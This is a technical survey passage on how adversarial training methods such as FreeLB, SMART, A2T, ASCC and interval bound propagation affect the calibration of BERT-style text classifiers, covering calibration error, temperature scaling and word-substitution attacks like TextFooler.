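# How adversarial training affects the calibration of text classifiers and language models

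## Calibration and how it is measured on clean and attacked text

A text classifier reads a passage and returns a label, such as "positive" for a film review, along with a probability that the label is right. Small edits to the passage can flip the label even when a human reader would notice no change in meaning. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs they have altered, within a set limit, to raise its loss (the measure of error that training lowers). Some methods, such as FreeLB and SMART, alter the numerical vectors (embeddings) that represent the words, and others replace the words themselves. Developers mostly judge these methods by accuracy, the share of labels that are right, which does not measure whether the probabilities are reliable. In a well-calibrated model, answers given at 90% are right nine times in ten, on both ordinary and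 altered text. Adversarial training might improve calibration or worsen it, possibly by making the model give too little probability to answers that are right.

Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, so two models that pick the same labels have the same accuracy even if one gives those labels a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. A defence aimed at accuracy therefore doesn't constrain how high that probability is, and training on deliberately difficult inputs may well change it. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that one adversarial training procedure made DeBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, nearly 100% confident on almost every input, while accuracy on clean text fell by only about one percentage point.

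### Confidence, calibration error and the signed gap

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Confidence is the probability of the label that the model picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, at every level of confidence $p$, a share $p$ of its answers is right:

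$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the chosen label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right.

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

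$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The signed confidence gap, which needs no bins, is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. It is positive when a model is overconfident overall and negative when it is underconfident overall.

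Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those (90%) are right. Forty have a confidence of 0.70, and 32 of those (80%) are right. The model is 5 points overconfident in the upper bin and 10 points underconfident in the lower one, so ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Mean confidence is 85% and accuracy is 86%, so the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −1 point. Judged by the gap alone, the model would seem almost perfectly calibrated. ECE doesn't show which way the model errs, since a nonzero ECE can mix over- and underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split calibration error exactly into those two parts. Here they are 3 points of overconfidence and 4 of underconfidence, which add up to the ECE and differ by the signed gap.

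ECE can never be smaller than the absolute signed gap. With $w_m = |B_m|/n$ for the share of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \le \sum_m w_m\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

The middle step uses the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the same bound for the exact calibration error, without bins. They multiply the average confidence on wrong answers by the error rate, then subtract the product of the accuracy and the average shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers. The difference equals mean confidence minus accuracy.

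*Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) shows that ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout. Real models can come close to this. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained Google's T5-base model on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 86.50% and mean confidence 94.85%, and the ECE of 8.35 points exactly matched the gap. They also trained the model with label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing training targets with softer ones. Its mean confidence was then only 0.66 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 3.41 points, because overconfidence in some predictions mostly offset underconfidence in others. When a study reports accuracy and mean confidence but not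 ECE, the size of the gap is still a lower bound on ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration comes from logits whose overall scale is wrong, which temperature scaling can correct by dividing them all by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. Developers freeze the model's weights and choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. Because $T$ is positive, the order of the logits stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

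Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. It cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53 to 1.26 percentage points on a 110-layer image classifier, and from 6.63 to 1.84 on a recurrent network that classified the sentiment of film reviews. It did not improve a news classifier whose ECE was already 0.85.

A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, but in the example above the 0.95 group should come down and the 0.70 group should go up. If the task has two labels, a $T$ of about 1.34 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.90, but it also lowers 0.70 to 0.65, even though 80% of the answers in that group are right. ECE falls only to about 5.9 points, and the signed gap widens from minus 1 to about minus 5.9. No choice of $T$ gets ECE below roughly 5.5.

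The overall scale of the logits matters when comparing adversarial training with standard fine-tuning, which fits a pretrained model to clean examples of a task. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats this scale as a confounder that can hide real trends between models, and uses temperature scaling to remove it. If an adversarially trained model is worse calibrated than a fine-tuned one before scaling, but equally well calibrated once each model has its own temperature, the training has mostly changed the size of the logits, which is easy to correct. A difference that remains after scaling reflects more than logit size. The correction holds only for text like the held-out set used to fit $T$, which is usually clean, so it may not hold for attacked text.

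### Text under attack

Calibration results on attacked text depend on how the text was perturbed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later studies often reuse. It ranks the words in a passage by how much deleting each one lowers the model's probability for the correct label. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate sentence encoder. If any remaining synonyms change the model's prediction, the attack uses the one of those closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves to the next word. TextFooler needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights.

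The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a sentence-inference task. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with changes to only 6.1% of the words. In samples of 100, human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of the short film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

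A direct attack builds its texts against the model under test. A transferred attack builds them against one model and then runs them on another. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses the words "targeted" and "static" for nearly the same distinction. Transferred attacks are much easier to withstand. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, it labelled 87.9% correctly. On SNLI texts that had fooled two older models, BERT's accuracy was 67.7% and 59.3%. Even a small change to a model makes the attack less effective. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), TextFooler texts that fooled the original classifier every time fooled a version with randomised attention 33.48% of the time.

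Direct attacks have an awkward consequence for calibration. Researchers often keep only the successful ones, and on those the model is wrong every time. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, and the formula collapses:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - 0\bigr| = \text{mean confidence}$$

With two labels, a model's confidence in its chosen label is at least 0.5. Its predictions on successful direct attacks are all wrong, so ECE on those texts is at least 50 points. A model that gave every text 0.5 would get the best possible score, as would any model at a high enough temperature. ECE on these texts fairly measures how confident the model is when fooled, but not whether confidence tracks accuracy, because accuracy does not vary. Keeping the failed attacks in the test set restores some variation, but at an accuracy of 11.5%, ECE still cannot be lower than the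 signed gap, which is mean confidence minus 11.5 points.

Measured calibration also depends on when the attack stops. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips tends to end just past the decision boundary, where the top two labels are equally probable. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that TextFooler and a character-level attack left mostly examples with a small difference between the top two probabilities. They then let the attacks continue until the wrong label reached a set probability, 0.9 on three of their datasets. Human raters thought the meaning was almost as well preserved (3.90 against 3.96 out of 5 on film reviews), but two existing detectors of attacked text, which had worked well on the ordinary versions, did worse than random guessing. With a threshold of 0.9, every successful attack produces a wrong prediction with at least 90% confidence, so ECE on those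 texts is at least 90 points, whatever it would have been for the same model under the ordinary rule. Attacks that stop at the first label flip don't always end near the boundary, since one swapped word can carry a text well past it. In the experiments of Raina and colleagues, standard DeBERTa still averaged 86% confidence on film reviews after a word-substitution attack, against 97% on the clean ones.

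Transferred attacks avoid zero accuracy, because the tested model gets some of the texts right, and they allow two models to be tested on identical inputs. However, they bias the comparison if the texts were generated by attacking the standard model. The standard model is then tested on a direct attack and the adversarially trained model on a transferred one, so the adversarially trained model would look better even if its training had achieved nothing. It is better to generate the texts by attacking a third model.

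### The limits of ECE

The value of ECE depends on the bins. Neural networks put most of their predictions near the top of the scale, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) observes that one or two bins therefore supply most of the total. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors of opposite sign cancel inside a bin. With a single bin, ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap. Splitting bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases sampling noise, and the absolute value counts that noise as error. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten predictions at 0.9 in a bin, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 7 points, compared with under 1 point for a thousand predictions. Because of these opposing effects, some researchers warn that ECE comes out too low, while Berta and colleagues describe it as biased upward.

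*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and text studies use different numbers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Chen and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, which would put about 18 in each bin on a test set of 1,821 film reviews. The choice still matters for newer models. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on the MMLU knowledge test by up to about 13% of its value. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the error without assumptions about the data. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean very little. Comparisons within one paper are safer, although ECE is noisier for a training method that spreads confidence over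 more bins.

Accuracy also affects ECE. A model that gives 0.99 to everything and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 2 points, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this case. Guo and colleagues had already noticed that their two datasets with ECE below 1 point were also the ones with error rates below 3%. Wenger and colleagues point out that a useless model can also be perfectly calibrated, such as one that always returns 0.5 on a balanced two-label task. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. If an overconfident model loses a point of accuracy and keeps the same confidence, its ECE rises by about a point.

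Averaging calibration results over datasets can hide that a model is overconfident on some and underconfident on others. The label-smoothed T5 of Chen and colleagues was 5.5 points underconfident on Amazon reviews, with an ECE of 6.78, and 2.8 points overconfident on film reviews from another source, with an ECE of 5.55. The average ECE of 6.2 does not show that the two datasets call for opposite corrections.

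A low ECE also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. For *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa (Facebook's retrained version of BERT), on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based when one of the three words that influenced it most was also among the words most strongly tied to the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a topic task, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-based and ECE was about 1 point. On a hate-speech dataset, the share was nearly the same, but ECE was 36 to 48 points. The shortcuts mostly led to correct answers on AG News and were wrong more often on the hate-speech dataset.

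The study's broader claim, that better-calibrated models rely on shortcuts more, has weaker support. BERT on a question-classification task had the highest shortcut rate in the study but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 39 points. The counting rule also counts legitimate evidence as a shortcut, such as "awesome" in a positive review. And the ECEs of 44 to 47 points on SST-2, a two-label film-review task, seem inconsistent with F1 scores that work out at 90 to 95, because they would require confidence close to the minimum of 0.5. Perhaps the calculation used something other than the probability of the chosen label. The contrast between news and hate speech is still enough to show that a model can have a very low ECE and rely on cues that would fail elsewhere.

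### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

Most of the evidence on adversarial training and calibration in text concerns BERT and RoBERTa, so their calibration after standard fine-tuning is the baseline. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured it on three tasks: sentence inference, paraphrase detection and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. For each task, they trained on one dataset and tested on both that dataset and a second, unfamiliar one. They computed ECE with 10 bins and averaged it over five runs. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on the first dataset.

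| Test set | BERT | BERT, scaled | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.54 | 1.14 | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| Quora pairs (familiar) | 2.71 | 0.97 | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.49 | 0.85 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| Twitter pairs (unfamiliar) | 8.51 | 7.15 | 9.55 | 7.86 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 12.62 | 12.83 | 11.93 | 11.22 |

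Temperature scaling had little to improve on text similar to the training data, where the fitted temperatures were mostly between 1 and 1.4, indicating mild overconfidence. Calibration errors were several times larger on unfamiliar text. A temperature fitted on other data reduced them on MNLI but hardly at all on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.68%, down from 82.45% on SWAG.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which spreads probability over the labels during training. It raised RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI from 1.93 to 6.38 but lowered it on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14. An adversarial training method that only lowers confidence could likewise raise ECE on clean, familiar text and lower it on hard text, without making confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

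Other researchers judge the baseline calibration less favorably. Bihani and Rayz cite Kong and colleagues (2020) for the view that fine-tuning makes such models more miscalibrated. Chen and colleagues directly questioned the finding of good calibration. In their experiments with RoBERTa-base and T5-base, confidence in both right and wrong answers kept rising during training. They attributed the low ECE on familiar data to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. T5's average confidence on the MNLI questions it got wrong was 84%. On ANLI, a harder inference set with three possible labels, it was right 31% of the time, with a mean confidence of 86%.

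## How the training methods work

Standard fine-tuning lowers a model's average loss on the training texts as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each text that a set limit allows. As a formula, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $(x, y)$ for a training text and its label, $\delta$ for the change to the input, and $\epsilon$ for the perturbation radius, the largest change the procedure allows. $L$ is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Training alternates between the inner maximisation, which searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that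 change.

For images, the inner search is fairly simple. Every pixel value can change slightly, and the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each input number) shows which way to move it. Words are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so the search has to try replacing whole words, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) notes that a text with $N$ words and $M$ substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion. For IMDB film reviews, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of $10^{31}$ altered texts per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

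Replacing a word can also change the correct label. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that without human checks, it is unclear how to swap words and keep the label valid, because a word's meaning depends on its context. FreeLB and other methods therefore leave the words unchanged and search for small shifts in their embeddings. Methods that stay closer to real words have to reduce the computation the search needs or do without the search.

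### Adversarial and virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the embedding approach to text, using recurrent networks. They join the embeddings of all the words into one long vector $s$ and assume that the log-probability of the true label is roughly linear around it:

$$\log p(y \mid s+r) \approx \log p(y \mid s) + g\cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

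Among all shifts $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$, the one pointing directly against $g$ lowers this the most, so the search needs only one gradient:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\,\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on the clean embeddings and the cross-entropy on the shifted ones. A shift of fixed size would become negligible if the model learned very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the embeddings to zero mean and unit variance.

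A radius of 5.0 worked well on IMDB. The radius limits the shift to the whole review, which averages 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers. A vector of that size with unit variance has a length of about 247, so the shift is about 2% of the input's length. Random shifts helped less than adversarial ones because, in so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss.

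Virtual adversarial training, from the same paper, replaces the true label with the model's own prediction. It measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero only when the two are identical. The extra loss term is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,p(\cdot \mid s;\hat\theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid s+r_{\text{v-adv}};\theta)\,\bigr]$$

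where $\hat\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current weights, so the clean prediction acts as a fixed target. Finding the worst shift takes one more trick. At $r=0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives no direction to follow. The method therefore adds a tiny random shift first, takes the gradient there, and scales it to length $\epsilon$.

The virtual adversarial loss term needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled text. On IMDB, virtual adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Miyato and colleagues presented both methods as ways to make a classifier generalise better. They did not propose them as a defence against attacks, because a shifted embedding matches no real word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

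### Projected gradient descent and FreeLB

A single step finds the worst shift only if the loss really is close to linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers had already established for images, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\Bigl(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\Bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The projection $\Pi$ moves the shift back to the boundary whenever a step takes it outside the permitted region. Plain PGD training then updates the weights using only the final shift. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

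FreeLB gets more out of those passes. For each batch of training texts it works as follows:

1. Add a small random shift $\delta_0$ to the embeddings.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute the gradients. The same backward pass gives a gradient for the weights and one for the shift.
3. Store the weight gradient, divided by $K$. Move the shift by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back if necessary.
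4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ stored gradients, then update the weights once with their sum.

The weights thus learn from every point on the path, and the objective is approximately

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t} L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $X$ is the matrix of embeddings and $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the shifts within $\alpha t$ of the random start and within $\epsilon$ of the clean text. The clean text itself never enters the loss. The nearest thing to it is the randomly shifted copy at $t=0$. The algorithm also never trains on the result of its last ascent step, so with $K=2$ half of the loss comes from random noise and half from a single step uphill.

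For the GLUE benchmark, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Zhu and colleagues used radii from 0.15 to 0.6, step sizes from 0.025 to 0.15, and two or three steps. On SST-2, the film-review task, the radius was 0.6, with a step size of 0.1 and $K=2$. The random start has a typical length of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.35, and the only ascent step that affects training can raise this to at most 0.45. The model therefore almost never trains at the stated radius, which is only an upper limit, and most of the shift is random.

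Dropout switches off random units of the network on each pass, so successive ascent steps would attack slightly different models. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the same units switched off for all $K$ steps. On RTE, a small inference task, RoBERTa-large reached a median accuracy of 88.13% with the fixed dropout pattern, 87.14% without it, and 85.61% with standard fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues, too, mainly wanted to improve accuracy on clean text, and FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4.

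FreeLB was still in use in 2026. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried it in a classifier of logical arguments but dropped it because a consistency penalty worked as well with less computation. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, used it as a baseline with the original range of radii.

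### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss on clean text and add a consistency penalty, which punishes the model when its prediction changes under a small shift:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)$$

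In this formula $x_i$ is the clean embedding, $\tilde{x}_i$ the shifted one, and $\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ the symmetrised KL divergence. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, 3 or 5. Virtual adversarial training has a similar penalty but holds the clean prediction fixed. In SMART's objective both predictions depend on the current weights, so training can reduce the divergence by changing either one.

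The second part of SMART is a proximal term, a penalty on moving too far in one update:

$$\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_s\bigl(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde\theta_t$ is a running average of earlier weights, and $\mu$ was 1. Such a term usually keeps the parameters near their previous values. This one does so indirectly, by comparing the model's predictions on clean training texts under the new and old weights, so the weights can change freely as long as the predictions stay the same.

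SMART's proximal term involves no adversarial search, which complicates any comparison between SMART and standard fine-tuning. In tests with BERT-base, the full method raised accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%, and accuracy was still 70.8% after Jiang and colleagues removed the consistency penalty. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where the full method reached 85.6%, against 84.8% without the penalty, 85.4% without the proximal term, and 84.5% for standard fine-tuning. A change in SMART's calibration could likewise come from either the penalty or the proximal term.

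The SMART paper limits each entry of the shift to a magnitude of $10^{-5}$. For a text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, the total length of the shift is then at most about 0.003, roughly 50 to 200 times less than FreeLB's radii. The released code may not follow this limit. A user reported on GitHub that the code adds the random noise to the scaled gradient and then divides the sum by its largest entry, whereas the paper normalises the gradient alone. This would leave a shift whose largest entry is 1, unless a later line shrinks it. Results obtained with the public code may therefore reflect a much larger radius than the paper gives.

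### Training on altered texts

The simplest word-based method is to attack a trained model once, add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and train again. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on BERT. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 19.1% to 38.6%, while clean accuracy barely changed (94.5% against 94.4%). On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy under attack rose only from 10.3% to 19.0%. The developer has to know the attack in advance, and the added texts become less useful as training changes the weights, because they were made to fool an earlier version of the model.

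A2T, the method of Yoo and Qi, renews the attack during training. The model first trains on clean text for one epoch (one pass through the data). Before each of the next three epochs, A2T attacks the current model until it has altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set, skipping any text on which the attack fails. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L\bigl(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y\bigr)$$

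where $A$ produces the altered text and $\alpha = 1$. All the clean texts stay in, so about one training text in six is an altered one.

Attacking the model repeatedly during training is practical only if each attack is fast. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes one run of the model per word. A2T ranks them by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes a single forward and backward pass for the whole text. It also uses a smaller sentence encoder to check that the meaning is preserved. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Because A2T attacks only between epochs, its adversarial texts still become slightly outdated as the model changes, but far less than a set computed once.

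### Mixtures of synonyms

ASCC, from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, combines the two approaches. It searches among embeddings, as FreeLB does, but only among mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes:

$$\hat{v}(x_i)=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,v\bigl(S(x_i)_j\bigr),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat{w}_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(\hat{w}_{ik})}$$

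$S(x_i)$ is the list of substitutes for word $x_i$, including the word itself, and $v$ gives their embeddings. The input is a weighted average of these embeddings, which for "good" might be 70% "good", 20% "fine" and 10% "decent". The softmax turns the numbers $\hat{w}$ into positive weights that sum to one, so the search can adjust $\hat{w}$ freely by gradient steps while the input stays inside the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all such averages.

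A mixture is still not a word, so ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread out and zero when one substitute has all the weight. This pushes the search towards real substitutions. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. The full objective is

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\hat{w}}\;-\log p(y \mid v(x))-\alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathcal{H}(w_i)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid v(x))\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat{v}(x))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

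where $L$ is now the number of words, $\mathcal{H}$ the entropy, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4$. The inner search takes ten gradient steps. The entropy term affects only the search, because it does not depend on the model's weights. The model itself learns from the clean cross-entropy and a consistency penalty, much as in SMART.

The shape of the region made a large difference. A recurrent network on IMDB was 79.0% accurate with the hull and 20.1% accurate with a ball around each word under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the same attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on clean text from 92.2% to 77.5%.

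In these experiments, the defence and the attack used the same list of synonyms. Robustness to substitutions from the defence's list carries over only partly to others. When Li and colleagues gave the defence and the attack different lists, BERT trained with ASCC had only 19.4% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. On AG News, its accuracy under the same attack rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when the defence was given the attack's list.

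### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted to word substitutions, computes a single upper bound on the loss across all permitted combinations of substitutes and trains the model to lower that bound. It doesn't need to search for adversarial substitutions.

The calculation starts with a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. If a word and its two substitutes have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in some coordinate, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.9 in that coordinate. The calculation then goes through the network layer by layer, using the ranges of each layer's inputs to find the ranges of its outputs. In a weighted sum, the highest possible output uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. The last layer gives a range for every logit.

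Suppose the true label's logit lies between 1.0 and 3.0 and the other label's between −0.5 and 1.5. In the worst case they are 1.0 and 1.5. The true label then has a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. There may be no real substitution that produces both values together, so the true worst case can be milder than the bound but not more severe. If the true label has the highest logit even in this worst case, no permitted combination of substitutions can change the answer, and the model is provably robust on that text.

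Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{z}\,(1-\kappa)\,f(z,\theta)+\kappa\,u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a labelled text, $f$ its ordinary loss, $u^{\text{final}}$ the upper bound and $\kappa$ a number between 0 and 1. If the clean logits in the example are 2.0 and 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.20, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the training loss is 0.59. Starting with full-sized boxes makes training difficult, so Jia and colleagues start with boxes of size zero and increase both the box size and $\kappa$ during training.

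On IMDB, their models reached 75% accuracy under attack, against 8% for standard training and 35% for ordinary augmentation, which adds altered texts to the training data. On SNLI, where the texts are single sentences with far fewer combinations, the bound gained little over augmentation. Their models reached 75%, against 71% for augmentation and 41% for standard training. The models were small networks rather than pretrained encoders such as BERT. Dong and colleagues argue that the method suits shallow networks, because the boxes take in more irrelevant space as a network gets deeper.

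### Design choices that bear on confidence

The methods differ in what they train the model to predict for an altered text. Suppose that a model gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on a clean text and 0.5 on the altered copy. Cross-entropy on the copy is 0.69, and it keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. A KL penalty towards the clean prediction is only 0.02, and it falls to zero once the copy also gets 0.6. Training towards the true label therefore pushes the model towards certainty on difficult inputs, while a consistency penalty only pushes it to make the same prediction for both texts, at any level of confidence.

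The radius determines how difficult those inputs are. When Li and colleagues raised FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1 for BERT on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 36.1% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%. Removing the limit gave the same result as a radius of 1, because $t$ ascent steps of size $\alpha$ can add at most $t\alpha$ to the length of the shift. Beyond that point, only more or larger steps make the training harder. With the limit removed, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack peaked at 30.

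Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as the usual radius for FreeLB, but Zhu and colleagues used that radius for only one small task and chose at least 0.15 for the others. Two studies of FreeLB may therefore have used training inputs of very different difficulty. Even at the same radius, difficulty can differ because the scale of the embeddings varies from model to model.

Keeping clean texts in the loss trains the model's confidence directly on the kind of input most users will judge it on. PGD and FreeLB train only on shifted copies of these texts, so they affect the model's confidence on clean texts only indirectly.

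| Method | Altered copy trained towards | Size of the change | Clean texts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | True label | About 5 per text, on rescaled embeddings | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | Clean prediction, frozen | About 5 per text, on rescaled embeddings | Yes |
| PGD | True label | 0.01 to 1 per text in tests on BERT | No |
| FreeLB | True label | Mostly 0.15 to 0.6 per text | No |
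| SMART | Clean prediction, not frozen | 0.00001 per entry, as stated | Yes |
| Added adversarial texts | True label | Whole words | Yes |
| A2T | True label | Whole words | Yes, with equal weight per text |
| ASCC | Clean prediction, not frozen | Any mixture of synonyms | Yes |
| Interval bound propagation | True label, through an upper bound | Box around all synonyms | Yes, with weight $1-\kappa$ |

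## What theory predicts about confidence

Theory supports two opposite predictions. With unlimited data, training on worst-case inputs should leave a model underconfident on clean ones, because it learns probabilities that are right for harder inputs. But a large model may be able to fit every training text and its altered copies. It can then lower the loss further only by becoming more certain, which leads to overconfidence. Which prediction applies depends on whether the altered copies cause training errors that the model can't eliminate.

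### Underconfidence in a simple example

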